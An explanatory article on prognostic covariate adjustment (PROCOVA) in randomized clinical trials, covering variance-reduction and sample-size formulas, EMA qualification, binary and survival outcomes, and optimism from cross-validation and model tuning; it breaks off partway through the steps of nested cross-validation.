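# Testing a prognostic model before a clinical trial relies on it

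## What a prognostic model does in a trial and why it needs testing first

In a clinical trial, a prognostic model is a function that predicts the outcome a participant would have on the control treatment (usually a placebo or the standard of care) from measurements made before treatment begins. Statisticians fit the function to records of past patients, often with machine learning, and then use its predictions in the analysis of a new trial. Good predictions account for part of the variation in participants' outcomes, which makes the estimate of the treatment's effect more precise. The sponsor, the company or institution responsible for the trial, can use that gain to get a more certain result or to enrol fewer people. In 2022 the European Medicines Agency (EMA), which evaluates medicines for the European Union, accepted one version of the method for phase 2 and phase 3 trials, the stages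 that test whether a drug works. But the sponsor has to choose the size of a trial before anyone has seen how well the model predicts its participants' outcomes.

### Noise between patients

In a two-arm randomized trial, chance assigns each participant to a treatment arm, which receives the new drug, or a control arm, which receives a placebo or standard care. When the outcome is continuous (measured on a numerical scale, such as blood pressure or a memory test score), the simplest estimate of the treatment effect is the average outcome in the treatment arm minus the average in the control arm. Because no patient trait influences the assignment, the arms differ only through the treatment and chance.

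Chance can have a large effect on a trial's results. In an Alzheimer's trial by Quinn and colleagues, 238 people took the fatty acid DHA and 164 took a placebo, and their scores on a cognitive test, the ADAS-Cog 11, were tracked for 18 months. Schuler, Walsh and colleagues (2021), in *Increasing the efficiency of randomized trial estimates via linear adjustment*, later worked out how they would have planned this trial. From older studies, they estimated that the 18-month change in score has a standard deviation of nearly 8 points among patients on standard care. They wanted to detect an effect of 2.25 points, so one patient's result provides almost no evidence about the drug. With 402 patients, the standard error of the estimated effect (its typical error from chance alone) is about 0.8 points, and the trial would detect a true effect of 2.25 points about four times in five.

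That last figure is the trial's power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size if it exists. Planners commonly aim for 80% or 90%. A type I error is finding an effect where there is none, and regulators insist on a low limit for its probability. Enrolling more people raises power, but it also costs more, takes longer and means more people take an unproven drug.

Covariate adjustment raises power without more people. A baseline covariate is anything that investigators record about a participant before treatment starts, such as age or the first test score. Suppose that patients with poor first scores decline faster, and that the treatment arm happens to contain more of them. The raw difference between the averages then makes the drug look worse than it is. A regression can estimate how strongly the covariate goes with the outcome and remove the part of the difference that comes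 from the imbalance. For a single covariate M,

adjusted effect = (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − b × (M̄₁ − M̄₀),

where Ȳ₁ and Ȳ₀ are the average outcomes in the treatment and control arms, M̄₁ and M̄₀ are the average covariate values, and b is the slope that the regression finds between covariate and outcome. For a continuous outcome and a linear model, statisticians call this analysis of covariance, or ANCOVA. The imbalance is no bias. According to *Planning a method for covariate adjustment in individually randomised trials*, it is random error, which the ordinary confidence interval already reflects; adjustment narrows the interval.

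### One score in place of many covariates

Adjusting for one covariate can help a trial's analysis, but regulators advise against adjusting for many. With many covariates and a limited number of participants, the regression fits chance patterns in the trial's data, and the leftover variation looks smaller than it is. *A Tutorial on Improving RCT Power Using Prognostic Score Adjustment* (Højbjerre-Frandsen, Jeppesen and colleagues, 2025) explains that the resulting tests produce too many type I errors. A prognostic model avoids this problem by combining all the covariates into one number per participant, the prognostic score, using weights estimated from earlier patients' data. The trial's regression then has only one more slope to estimate, even if the model's input was a brain scan.

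A machine-learned score can also capture relationships that a straight line misses. The tutorial simulates an outcome that depends on how far a covariate lies from zero in either direction. A straight line fitted to such data is flat, so ordinary adjustment does not improve precision. In a trial of 500 with a true effect of 1, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.925 to 1.182 without the score, and from 0.903 to 1.050 with a score from a model trained on 3,000 simulated past patients. All of this gain comes from the score capturing the curved relationship. Schuler and colleagues show that a score adds nothing if it is only a weighted sum of covariates already in the regression.

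Doctors' composite scales, such as the Framingham score for cardiovascular risk, are simple prognostic models, and trialists have long adjusted for them. Tukey (1993), in *Tightening the Clinical-Trial*, recommended merging many covariates into one or a few compound ones before adjusting, and observed that imperfect adjustments can help almost as much as perfect ones. Tukey took the weights from the trial itself, by regressing the outcome on each covariate within each arm and pooling the results. The term "prognostic score" comes from Hansen (2008), in *The prognostic analogue of the propensity score*, and was originally used for observational studies, which need another way to compare like with like because they lack randomization. Højbjerre-Frandsen, van der Laan and Schuler (2026), in *Powering RCTs for marginal effects with GLMs using prognostic score adjustment*, credit Deng and colleagues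 (2013) with learning the compound covariate from historical data. Schuler and colleagues independently had the same idea and added a power calculation and a proof that, under certain conditions, no reasonable competing estimator is more precise. Holzhauer and Adewuyi (2023) called such covariates "super-covariates", a name many statisticians now use.

### The three steps of PROCOVA

Schuler and several co-authors worked at Unlearn.AI, a San Francisco company that turned the method into a procedure called PROCOVA (prognostic covariate adjustment) and asked the EMA to qualify it. Unlearn.AI's handbook for trial statisticians describes the statistician's part in each of the procedure's three steps, and much of the handbook appears in the company's *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021* (2021).

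Step 1 is to train and evaluate the model. Developers train it on patients from the control arms of past trials or from observational studies. The trial statistician then needs the correlation between the model's scores and actual outcomes in a separate dataset that the developers did not use for training. The patients in this dataset should resemble those in the target trial, where the score will be used. If that trial is for people over 65 with severe disease, the dataset should contain no younger or milder cases. The handbook advises against using PROCOVA if no separate dataset exists.

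In step 2, the statistician sets the sample size. They lower the correlation as a precaution and enter it into the usual calculation with the target effect, the standard deviation of the outcome, the expected dropout and the significance level. They then compare PROCOVA with ANCOVA using a few ordinary covariates and with no adjustment, because a costly model may offer little beyond the first test score. The trial protocol records the choice.

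Step 3 comes after the trial ends and its database is locked. The model, unchanged since before the trial, computes a score for every participant in both arms from baseline data alone. A linear regression then estimates the treatment effect with the score as a covariate.

### Why a poor model leaves the estimate valid

Adjusting for a prognostic score introduces little bias in a trial of reasonable size, even if the model is wrong. Suppose the score were computed from each participant's date of birth. Because treatment is randomized, the difference M̄₁ − M̄₀ in the formula above would average zero over many repetitions of the trial. Subtracting a multiple of it would move the estimate a little in any one trial and hardly at all on average. The slope b is also estimated from the new trial's data, so it would be close to zero for a score unrelated to the outcome, and the score would have little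 effect on the estimate. If a sponsor instead adds past patients directly to the control arm, the comparison is no longer fully randomized, and any difference between past and present patients carries into the estimated effect.

The argument does require the score to be independent of the trial's data. If developers could see outcomes by arm before settling on a model, they could choose, even unwittingly, the version whose chance imbalances between arms make the drug look better. The tutorial therefore advises finishing the model before anyone unblinds the trial, and not telling the people who compute the scores which treatment each patient received. Schuler and colleagues also assume that no trial patient's earlier records were used to train the model.

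EMA's *Qualification opinion for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2022) accepts the argument. The agency's committee on human medicines treats PROCOVA as a special case of ANCOVA and concludes that type I error control, unbiased estimation and the coverage of confidence intervals are "not dependent on the choice or performance of the prognostic model". It adds that these guarantees hold for sufficiently large samples, so smaller trials should take their p-values from the t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in the estimated variance. It also warns that a model trained on control patients may predict the control arm better than the treatment arm, which can raise the type I error rate in a trial with arms of unequal size unless the analysis uses a robust variance estimate.

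The committee declined to qualify any formal procedure for Step 1 because it could not foresee whether a model would succeed in every disease. It left each sponsor to show that its chosen model works.

### Two uses of a score

Validity never depends on the model, but the model still needs testing because of how the sponsor may use the expected gain. Unlearn.AI's submission to the EMA, *Request for CHMP Qualification for Prognostic Covariate Adjustment (PROCOVA™)* (2021), presents two applications. In one, the sponsor enrols as many people as an ordinary trial would need and adds the score to the analysis for extra power. In the other, the sponsor counts on the score in advance and enrols fewer people.

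In a full-sized trial, adjusting for a poor prognostic score does almost no harm. Schuler and colleagues simulated this by training a model on 10,000 artificial past patients, applying it to an artificial trial of 500, and repeating the process 10,000 times. When past and trial patients came from the same population, the mean squared error of the estimated treatment effect was 0.076 without adjustment, 0.051 after adjusting for ordinary covariates, and 0.017 after also adjusting for the score. They then trained the model on patients whose covariates ranged from −2 to 0 and ran the trial on patients whose covariates ranged from −1 to 1, so half of the trial's range was new to the model. The errors were now 0.077, 0.050 and 0.049, which means adding the score gave almost no benefit but did not increase the error.

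A prognostic model's accuracy matters more when a trial relies on the model to enroll fewer participants. *Digital twins in clinical trials*, an article by Unlearn.AI, gives the hypothetical example of a trial that could reach the same power with 800 participants instead of 1,000. A "digital twin" is the company's name for the model's forecast of how a participant would fare on the control treatment. For a real trial, the DHA trial, Schuler and colleagues calculated that using their model would reduce the number of participants needed for 80% power from 402 to 321. The model had a correlation of 0.44 with the outcome in the historical data, and a score reduces variance by roughly the square of its correlation.

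The same formulas show how a failed prediction affects power, taking the score as the only covariate. With all 402 participants, power is about 88% if the score correlates with the outcome at 0.44 and 80% if the score is worthless. With 321 participants, power is the planned 80% if the correlation holds but about 71% if the score is worthless. The chance of missing a drug that works then rises from 20% to about 29%. The type I error rate stays at its intended level, so checking it would not reveal the problem.

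The EMA's committee likewise warns that overly optimistic assumptions can lead to "too low sample sizes and inconclusive studies". It adds that most sponsors plan conservatively, ignoring the gains from covariates, so their trials tend to have more power than the protocol states. A sponsor who sets the sample size using a score's expected gains gives up that extra power. Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues treat this as an ethical matter in their tutorial, since an underpowered trial exposes people to a possibly harmful treatment without a fair chance of learning anything from it. Where no adequate outside dataset exists, they advise against using the score to reduce the sample size, which is a little more lenient than the handbook's advice not to use PROCOVA at all. The tutorial's position seems better, since a weak score does little harm to a full-sized trial.

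### Training, overfitting and optimism

The trial's design therefore depends on the correlation that the planner assumes. The most convenient estimate comes from the data used to build the model, and it tends to be too high. Developers build a model in two stages. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's internal numbers until its predictions fit the past patients as closely as possible. In tuning, the developers choose what the algorithm does not, such as which method to use, how complex the model can be and which covariates to include, usually by trying many versions and keeping the one that predicts best. The data from the patients used in both stages are called the development data.

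A flexible model learns some patterns that hold for the disease in general and others that hold only for the patients it was developed on. For example, the few left-handed men over 80 in the database may have happened to decline slowly. A model that has learned such chance patterns is overfitted, and it predicts outcomes less well for new patients than for its development patients. Tuning adds to the problem in a subtler way, because the best performer among a hundred candidates is likely to owe part of its lead to chance. Optimism is the amount by which the measured performance exceeds the model's performance on new patients. If a model's predictions correlate at 0.50 with the outcomes of its development patients and at 0.35 with those of new patients, the optimism is 0.15. The possible reduction in sample size is proportional to the square of the correlation, so a planner who trusts the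 first figure removes 25% of the participants when the model can make up for only about 12%.

Regulators are wary of adding many covariates to a trial's regression because too many can corrupt the trial's error rates. An overfitted prognostic model leaves those rates intact and misleads only the people who decide how many participants to enrol, so the sponsor can test for the problem while planning the trial. The EMA's committee singles out machine learning as a source of the risk and asks sponsors to measure the correlation on data independent of the training data. Even that measurement can mislead if the target trial's patients, standard of care or completeness of records differ from those in the test data. The trial's regression can scale the score up or down as a whole, but the internal weights are fixed, so the regression cannot correct the balance among the score's inputs.

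## Variance reduction as the measure of a model's value

A prognostic model's value to a trial is the proportion by which adjusting for its score lowers the variance of the estimated treatment effect. For a continuous outcome, this proportion is roughly the square of the correlation between the score and the outcome. The smaller DHA trial relied on this rule. Its derivation is short and shows which properties of a model matter to a trial.

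### From a correlation to a sample size

Take a trial with n participants, half in each arm, and let σ² be the variance of the outcome within an arm. The average of n/2 outcomes has variance 2σ²/n. The unadjusted effect is the difference between two such averages, and since the arms are independent, their variances add:

variance without adjustment = 4σ²/n.

The adjusted effect is (Ȳ₁ − Ȳ₀) − b × (M̄₁ − M̄₀), where M now stands for the prognostic score. Rearranging the terms turns this into the average of Y − bM in the treatment arm minus the average of Y − bM in the control arm. Adjustment therefore swaps each participant's outcome for the outcome minus b times the score, and the variance of the estimate becomes 4/n times the variance of Y − bM. If s is the standard deviation of the score,

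Var(Y − bM) = σ² − 2bρσs + b²s².

The slope b = ρσ/s makes this as small as possible, and it is also the slope that the regression finds in a large trial. Substituting it gives σ² − 2ρ²σ² + ρ²σ², which is (1 − ρ²)σ², so

variance with adjustment = (1 − ρ²) × 4σ²/n.

The usual sample-size formula is n = 4σ²(z₁ + z₂)²/δ², where σ² is the variance of the outcome, δ is the target effect, and the two z-values depend only on the significance level and the power (1.96 and 0.84 for a two-sided 5% test with 80% power). Adjusting for a model's prediction replaces σ² with (1 − ρ²)σ², where ρ is the correlation between the prediction and the outcome. Since n is proportional to σ², this multiplies n by 1 − ρ², whatever the target effect or the power. A correlation of 0.3 reduces the sample size by 9%, 0.5 by 25% and 0.7 by 49%.

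In *A simple sample size formula for analysis of covariance*, Borm, Fransen and Lemmens (2007) showed that ANCOVA reduces the required sample size by the share of the outcome's variance that the covariate explains. Schuler and colleagues later derived the same rule without assuming any particular distribution for the outcome. They also report folk wisdom among biostatisticians that a good prognostic model explains 10% to 30% of the variance, which would make a trial 10% to 30% smaller. A sponsor who keeps the full sample size gains power instead. According to *A Rule of Thumb for the Power Gain due to Covariate Adjustment* (2023), adjustment multiplies the power of a trial that starts at 80% by about 1 + ρ²/2, where ρ is the correlation between the covariate and the outcome. A correlation of 0.5 therefore raises power to about 90%.

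The derivation assumes that the outcome has the same variance in both arms and the same correlation with the score. The factor 1 − ρ² then holds for any split of participants between the arms. ρ must be the correlation within an arm, as Yang (2026) specifies in *Digital Twins for Clinical Development*, because pooling the arms would mix the treatment effect into the outcome's variance. The trial must also be large enough for the regression to estimate the slope precisely. Estimating the slope multiplies the variance by about 1 + 1/(n − 4), an increase of a quarter of one percent with 400 participants but nearly 4% with 30.

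The formula also treats the score as a fixed function of the baseline data, although developers estimated that function from a finite set of past patients. *On the uncertainty from the first-stage estimation of prognostic covariate adjustment* (2026) compares the usual variance estimator, which treats the model as known, with one that accounts for the uncertainty from estimating it. The simplification matters little for planning, because errors in the estimated model already lower its correlation with new patients' outcomes.

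### When the score predicts treated patients less well

A model trained on control patients may track outcomes less closely among people who take the drug. Schuler and colleagues cover this case with a formula that gives each arm its own variance and correlation. With subscript 0 for control and 1 for treatment, and π₀ and π₁ for the shares of participants in the two arms, n times the variance of the adjusted estimate is at most

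σ₀²/π₀ + σ₁²/π₁ − π₀π₁(ρ₀σ₀/π₀ + ρ₁σ₁/π₁)².

The first two terms are the unadjusted variance and the last is the part that the score removes. It is an upper bound because it ignores any further help from ordinary covariates in the same regression. With equal arms, the required sample size shrinks by the factor

1 − (ρ₀σ₀ + ρ₁σ₁)² / (2(σ₀² + σ₁²)).

If the variances are also equal, the saving is the square of the average of the two correlations. For example, if the score correlates at 0.5 with outcomes under control and at 0.3 under treatment, the saving is 0.4², or 16%. A planner who looked only at control patients would have expected 25%.

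Unequal allocation changes the weight given to each arm's correlation. With equal variances, the saving is (π₁ρ₀ + π₀ρ₁)², so each correlation is weighted by the other arm's share of participants. A trial that gives the drug to two participants for every one on placebo therefore gives the control correlation twice the weight, and in the example it would save about 19%. This formula holds only if the regression fits a separate slope in each arm. Schuler and colleagues show that with a single common slope, unequal arms and a treatment effect that varies between patients, adding a covariate can raise the variance.

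It is hard to know in advance how much weaker the correlation will be under treatment, because historical control data contain no treated patients. Unlearn.AI's handbook, in *Response to EMA Qualification Advice List of Issues Dated 2 December 2021*, gives one warning sign, which is a score that draws on a predictive biomarker (a measurement that identifies who will respond to the drug). Schuler and colleagues simulated a trial in which the drug removed the curved part of the relation between covariates and outcome, so a model trained on controls was partly wrong about treated patients. Adding the score to ordinary covariates lowered the mean squared error of the estimated effect by 30%, from 0.030 to 0.021, whereas the reduction was two-thirds when the drug's effect was the same for everyone.

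### Why correlation and not prediction error

Developers usually judge a model by its mean squared error or its calibration, but neither determines its value in a trial, because the trial's regression re-estimates the intercept and the slope. Mean squared error is the average squared gap between prediction and outcome. Calibration is whether predictions match outcomes on average, for example whether patients with a predicted decline of 5 points decline by an average of 5 points.

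Correlation suits this purpose because shifting a model's predictions by a constant or rescaling them by a positive factor changes neither the correlation nor the adjusted estimate. If a model predicts 3 points too much decline for every patient, its mean squared error is 9 points² higher than it would be without that bias. But the score enters the adjusted estimate only through the difference M̄₁ − M̄₀, so the constant cancels out. If the model doubles every prediction, the regression halves the slope b, and b × (M̄₁ − M̄₀) stays the same.

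A prognostic score can reduce variance even if it was trained to predict a different outcome from the one being analysed. In their re-analysis of the DHA trial, Schuler and colleagues took a score trained to predict change on the ADAS-Cog 11 test and used it to analyse an activities-of-daily-living scale, on which decline runs in the opposite direction. The score's mean squared error as a prediction of that scale would be meaningless, but adjusting for the score still narrowed the confidence interval. In the regression with a common slope, the interval's half-width was 2.43, compared with 2.58 for the analysis with ordinary covariates alone and 3.11 without adjustment.

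R², the share of variance explained, often causes confusion because the term is used for two quantities. One is the squared correlation. The other is 1 minus the mean squared error divided by the outcome's variance, and it is lowered by poor calibration. Schuler and colleagues equate ρ² with the model's out-of-sample R², which is right only for a calibrated model. If a score correlates at 0.5 with the outcome but varies as widely as the outcomes themselves, its error-based R² is zero even if its average is exactly right, yet adjusting for it would still remove 25% of the variance.

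For a yes-or-no outcome, developers often report the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a randomly chosen patient who has the event scored higher than one who does not. The AUC depends only on how the model ranks patients, so it does not measure how much of the outcome's variance the score explains. For example, a test that flags 70% of the patients who will have an event and 30% of those who will not has an AUC of 0.70 however common the event is. But the squared correlation between flag and outcome is 0.16 if half of all patients have the event, and about 0.035 if 5% do.

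Correlation also has a weakness, because it depends on how varied the patients are. Suppose a score explains 25% of the variance in a mixed historical population, and the trial's entry criteria halve the variance of the score while the unexplained variance stays the same. The score then explains only about 14% of the variance, even though its mean squared error is unchanged. A planner should therefore measure both ρ and σ in patients who match the target trial, keeping in mind that the measured correlation has sampling error.

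### What the score adds to ordinary covariates

A saving of ρ² is a saving against no adjustment at all. Few sponsors face that choice, since most trials can adjust for the baseline value of the outcome at almost no cost. The relevant quantity is then the incremental variance reduction, for which the handbook gives an approximation:

incremental reduction = 1 − (1 − B²)/(1 − A²).

Here A is the correlation between the outcome and the usual covariates, alone or in a linear combination, and B is the correlation between the outcome and the score. The handbook lowers B by a safety factor before entering it in the formula. Adjusting for the covariates leaves a fraction 1 − A² of the variance, and adjusting for the score leaves 1 − B². The formula compares these two fractions.

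Suppose a trial needs 400 participants without adjustment. Adjusting for a baseline covariate with A = 0.4 leaves 84% of the variance, so the trial needs 336. Adjusting for a score with B = 0.5 leaves 75%, so the trial needs 300. The score reduces the sample size by 25% compared with the unadjusted design, but by only 10.7% (36 of 336 participants) compared with the covariate-adjusted design that the sponsor would otherwise have used. If A were also 0.5, using the score instead of the covariate would not reduce the sample size.

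The DHA trial shows how large this difference can be. The score's correlation of 0.44 with the outcome implies a saving of 19%, but the best single covariate in the historical data, a comprehension sub-score of the baseline test, correlated with the outcome at 0.39. By the handbook's formula, the score saves about 5% beyond that covariate. When Schuler and colleagues re-analysed the trial, the confidence interval's half-width fell from 2.02 without adjustment to 1.72 with 37 covariates, and to 1.69 with the score as well. The covariates thus removed about 27% of the variance, and the score removed about 3% of what remained. Trials rarely adjust for 37 covariates, as Schuler and colleagues acknowledge, so this comparison is harsher on the score than a typical design would be.

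The handbook's formula compares a trial that adjusts for the score alone with one that adjusts for the covariates alone. A sponsor would more often put both into the regression, and the exact comparison is then between the residual variance of the planned model with and without the score. The two comparisons agree if the score already contains all the information the covariates carry about the outcome, which in the example happens when the covariate and the score correlate at 0.8. If they correlate at only 0.5, the prognostic model has made poor use of the covariate, the regression recovers the information it missed, and the trial needs 288 participants instead of 300. The formula therefore never overstates the gain from adding the score if A and B are accurate. It does overstate the gain if the planner sets A too low, for instance by counting one covariate when the protocol lists four.

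Planners can make the exact comparison by fitting both regressions to patients from outside the training data. The R package *postcard* (2025) does part of this work by computing power for several planned analyses. In its worked example, an ordinary ANCOVA needs 244 participants and one that uses a prognostic score needs 201, or 18% fewer. The second figure is conservative because the package calculates it from the score's predictions alone, ignoring any additional benefit from the covariates.

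A score also has the advantage of being a single covariate, which correlations do not show. Leaving aside the variance it explains, each covariate in a regression reduces precision a little, because chance imbalances between the arms make the treatment effect harder to separate from the covariates. On that basis, Siegfried, Senn and Hothorn (2023), in *On the relevance of prognostic information for clinical trials*, put the expected variance with k covariates in a trial of n patients at (n − 4)/(n − 3 − k) times that with one. With 20 covariates, the variance is 5% higher in a trial of 400 and 25% higher in a trial of 100. They conclude that a large trial with a few covariates that act linearly should use plain ANCOVA without historical data. They prefer a score for a small trial with many covariates and a large historical database, provided that the covariates can explain more than about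 30% of the variance.

### How good a score has to be

Siegfried and colleagues also asked when historical data can shrink a trial by a worthwhile amount. In their theoretical model, each outcome is the sum of the treatment effect, a true prognostic score that nobody observes, and noise. R² is the share of the outcome's variance that the true score would explain. A second quantity, for which they write ρ and which is r here to avoid a clash, is the correlation between the score the model produces and the true one. A trial that needs n participants without adjustment then needs

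(1 − R²r²) × n.

The correlation between score and outcome is the product of R and r, so this is the earlier rule, rewritten to separate two causes of a low correlation. R² is low if the course of the disease is hard to predict from baseline data. A low r means that the model was trained on too few patients, or that the relation between covariates and outcome has changed since the historical data were collected.

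With R² = 0.5 and r = 0.8, the trial needs 68% of the original participants. As a rough guide, reducing the sample size by 20% requires an R² above 0.3 if r exceeds 0.8, and above 0.5 if r is about 0.6. Siegfried and colleagues suggest that a reduction under 10% may not justify the effort. According to folk wisdom, good models explain 10% to 30% of the variance, so many models are near or below the point where a smaller trial is worth planning.

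Under their model, the error-based R² measured on new patients is (2r − 1)R², while the true variance reduction is r²R². With R² = 0.5 and r = 0.6, the first is 10% and the second 18%. In simulations with random forests trained on 50, 100 or 10,000 historical patients, r²R² matched the variance reduction in the simulated trials, but the error-based figure was too low except with the largest historical sample. The size of the gap depends on the assumption that the estimated score varies as widely as the true one. Many learning methods pull uncertain predictions toward the average, which would make the gap smaller.

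Siegfried and colleagues argue that no one can estimate R² and r from historical data, so they advise sponsors to plan the trial at its traditional size, adjust for the score in the analysis, and treat any extra power as a "nest egg". Part of this objection is weaker than it looks, because a planner needs only the product of R² and r, which is the correlation between scores and outcomes and can be measured in an outside dataset. But such a dataset cannot show how far patients or care will have changed by the time of the trial, and the advice is still sound for that reason. They mention that one way around this problem is to measure the correlation among the trial's own control patients at an interim analysis.

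### Binary and time-to-event outcomes

Many trials count events, such as relapses or deaths, and the rule carries over to them with some changes. For a binary outcome analysed by logistic regression, Li, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2024), in *Prognostic Covariate Adjustment for Logistic Regression in Randomized Controlled Trials*, derive the factor

1 − Var(p) / (p̄(1 − p̄)),

where p is a participant's predicted probability of the event under control and p̄ is its average. Since p̄(1 − p̄) is the variance of a yes-or-no outcome, the fraction is again the share of variance that the predictions explain. If half the participants have a 20% risk and half have a 60% risk, p̄ is 0.4, the fraction is 0.04/0.24, and the trial needs about 17% fewer people. The formula is an approximation for small treatment effects.

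When the treatment effect is an odds ratio, however, the variance of the estimate is a misleading guide to the prognostic model's value. The odds ratio is non-collapsible, meaning its value changes when a prognostic covariate is added to the regression, even with perfect randomization. Adjustment moves the log odds ratio further from zero but also increases its standard error. In the example, the unadjusted estimate is about 17% smaller than the adjusted one, but its standard error is only about 9% smaller. The adjusted test therefore has more power, even though the adjusted estimate is less precise.

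A trial can avoid this difficulty by targeting a marginal effect, which compares the average outcome if everyone took the drug with the average if no one did. Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues do so with generalized linear models, which include logistic regression for binary outcomes and Poisson regression for counts. The analyst fits the regression with the prognostic score as a covariate, predicts each participant's outcome under both treatments, and compares the two averages. The variance of the result depends on how well the score predicts outcomes. Their planning formula uses the score's mean squared error on test data, which is conservative because the trial's regression can correct a badly scaled score.

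The planning formula is also conservative in how it handles the correlation between a patient's outcome on the drug and the same patient's outcome on control. No study can observe this correlation, so Højbjerre-Frandsen and colleagues assume only that it is not negative. For a difference in means, with equal arms and equal variances, the resulting bound is (1.5 − ρ²) times the unadjusted variance. A planner who relies on this bound would get a smaller trial than an unadjusted calculation gives only if the model explains more than half the variance, even though under a constant treatment effect adjustment reduces the variance by a fraction ρ².

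With time-to-event outcomes, such as survival time, some patients have had no event when the study ends, so their event times are unknown and can't be correlated with a score. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Power in Randomized Controlled Trials with Time-to-Event Endpoints*, use the martingale residual instead. This is 1 if the patient had the event and 0 if not, minus the number of events expected for an average patient over the same follow-up. Someone who dies when the expected number is 0.3 has a residual of 0.7, and someone still alive when it is 1.2 has a residual of −1.2. Developers train the model to predict this residual in historical controls, and ρ is the correlation between the score and the residual.

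Most survival trials summarise their results with a hazard ratio, which, like the odds ratio, is non-collapsible, so adding the score to the usual Cox regression would change its meaning. Zhou and colleagues instead use a covariate-adjusted log-rank test, which leaves the meaning unchanged. They show that, when the treatment effect is zero or small, this adjustment multiplies both the variance of the log hazard ratio and the number of events the trial must observe by 1 − ρ². The trial can therefore have a shorter follow-up instead of fewer participants.

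They checked the rule in simulated trials of 200 and 400 patients, with a model trained on 300 historical controls. When the historical patients resembled the trial's and the drug had no effect, ρ was 0.68 in the smaller trials. By the rule, 53.8% of the variance should have remained, and 53.9% did. When the historical data lacked the most important covariate, ρ was 0.05 and the variance hardly changed. In both cases the type I error rate stayed close to 5%. Zhou and colleagues then trained a model on 604 control patients from one colorectal cancer trial and applied it to another with 1,186 participants, where it lowered the variance by 17.6%. Median survival in the two control groups was almost identical, at 12.1 and 12.2 months, so the old patients matched the new ones unusually closely.

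## Cross-validation and nested cross-validation on the development data

Developers often have no outside dataset for measuring the correlation between a prognostic score and the outcome, and setting aside part of the development data leaves fewer patients for training. Cross-validation lets them estimate the correlation from the development data alone, by training the model several times and testing it each time on patients left out of training. The estimate is usually sound if the developers fixed every modelling decision beforehand. It becomes too high when they use the same cross-validation results to choose a model and to report how good it is.

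### How cross-validation works

The common form, K-fold cross-validation, has six steps.

1. Assign the development patients at random to K groups of equal size, called folds. K is usually 5 or 10.
2. Set one fold aside and train the model on the patients in all the others.
3. Use that model to predict the outcomes of the patients in the fold set aside.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until each fold has been the one set aside. Every patient now has a prediction from a model trained without them.
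5. Compare the predictions with the observed outcomes.
6. Train the final model on all the patients.

With 1,000 patients and five folds, each round trains a model on 800 patients and tests it on the other 200, so all 1,000 are used for testing by the end. A single split into 800 and 200 would test on only 200. Leave-one-out cross-validation is the extreme case, in which each fold is a single patient.

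Step 5 can give a misleading result if the measure is a correlation. Suppose a model has learned nothing and predicts the average outcome of its training patients for everyone. Under leave-one-out cross-validation, removing a patient with a high outcome lowers the average of the rest, so the patients with the highest outcomes get the lowest predictions. The correlation across all patients is then exactly −1, although a model that has learned nothing should score about 0. With five or ten large folds the distortion is small, and developers can avoid it by computing the correlation within each fold and averaging the results.

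The models in steps 2 to 4 train on fewer patients than the final model, so cross-validation tends to understate performance a little. This bias is usually much smaller than the random error in the estimate, but it can matter when there are few patients and many covariates.

Cross-validation gives a misleading result if any step that uses the outcomes happens before the data are split. *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection* (Varma and Simon, 2006) describes a common case from gene-expression research. Researchers use all their samples to pick the genes that best separate two groups of patients, then cross-validate only the classifier (a model that sorts patients into groups) built on those genes. Because the held-out patients have already influenced the choice of genes, the estimated error can be close to zero even when the two groups do not differ.

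### Why the best of many scores is too high

Using cross-validation to choose a model's settings and then reporting the best score is a milder form of testing a model on its training patients. Each version of the model is scored on patients it was not trained on, but the best of many versions scores highest partly by chance, so its score is too high.

Varma and Simon illustrate this with a short calculation. Suppose m versions all have the same true error rate, and each estimate is as likely to fall below that rate as above it. If the estimates are independent, the probability that the lowest one is below the true rate is

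1 − (1/2)^m.

It is 50% for one version, 97% for five and 99.9% for ten.

The best score overshoots more when the scores are noisier. Suppose 20 versions of a prognostic model each have a true correlation of 0.35 with the outcome. With 300 development patients, the standard error of a measured correlation is about 0.05. The largest of 20 independent estimates lies on average 1.87 standard errors above the truth, at about 0.44. The planner would expect a variance reduction of nearly 20% when the true reduction is 12%. If the trial needs 1,000 participants without adjustment, the planner would enrol about 800 instead of the 880 required. With 3,000 development patients, the standard error falls to 0.016 and the average highest score to 0.38. Real candidates resemble one another, so their errors are correlated and the overshoot is smaller than in this example.

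Varma and Simon measured the effect by simulation. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 40 samples in two equal classes and 6,000 simulated gene measurements per sample. The genes had the same distribution in both classes, so every classifier had a true error rate of 50%. They used cross-validation to tune two kinds of classifier. Shrunken centroids, which compares a sample with the average profile of each class, had one setting to tune, and the support vector machine had two. The lowest cross-validated error across settings averaged 37.8% for shrunken centroids and 41.7% for the support vector machine, but both were wrong half the time on 20,000 fresh samples. The estimate was more than 20 percentage points too low on over a fifth of the datasets.

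Forty samples and 6,000 measurements are an extreme case. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, used more ordinary data, 13 benchmark classification problems with between 2 and 60 covariates and mostly a few hundred training cases. They tuned two settings of a kernel ridge regression, a method that fits smooth curves, either once on all the data before tenfold cross-validation or afresh within each fold. Tuning on all the data gave a lower estimated error rate on all 13 problems, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. The largest gap was on a breast cancer dataset, where the estimate was 26.3% with tuning on all the data and 27.5% with tuning within each fold. These differences are far smaller than Varma and Simon's, but Cawley and Talbot note that many are as large as the typical difference between competing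 algorithms.

Tuning can also make the model itself worse. Cawley and Talbot generated 1,000 artificial datasets of 64 cases and tuned a classifier on each by fourfold cross-validation, adjusting the settings step by step. The average cross-validated error fell throughout, but the true error fell for only the first 30 to 40 steps and then rose, because further changes fitted peculiarities of the 64 cases. The cross-validated error alone would therefore not have shown a developer when to stop.

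Cawley and Talbot found that the bias differs between candidates, so it does not cancel when developers compare them. They tested another shortcut, in which researchers tune on the first five versions of a dataset and reuse the median settings for the rest. This shortcut favoured the methods whose tuning was least reliable. Kernel ridge regression tuned on five or fewer random splits of the data ranked poorly when they repeated the tuning for every version, but the shortcut hid this weakness.

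### Nested cross-validation, step by step

The remedy is to treat tuning as part of training and repeat it whenever a fold is set aside. Nested cross-validation, also called double cross-validation, does this by using outer folds for evaluation and inner folds for every decision about the model.

1. Assign the development patients at random to outer folds, for example five, and set one of them aside.
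2. Divide the remaining patients into inner folds, for example five.
3. Cross-validate every candidate version over the inner folds. In each round, use only the inner training patients to fit the rule that fills in missing values (imputation), to select the covariates (feature selection) and to train the model.
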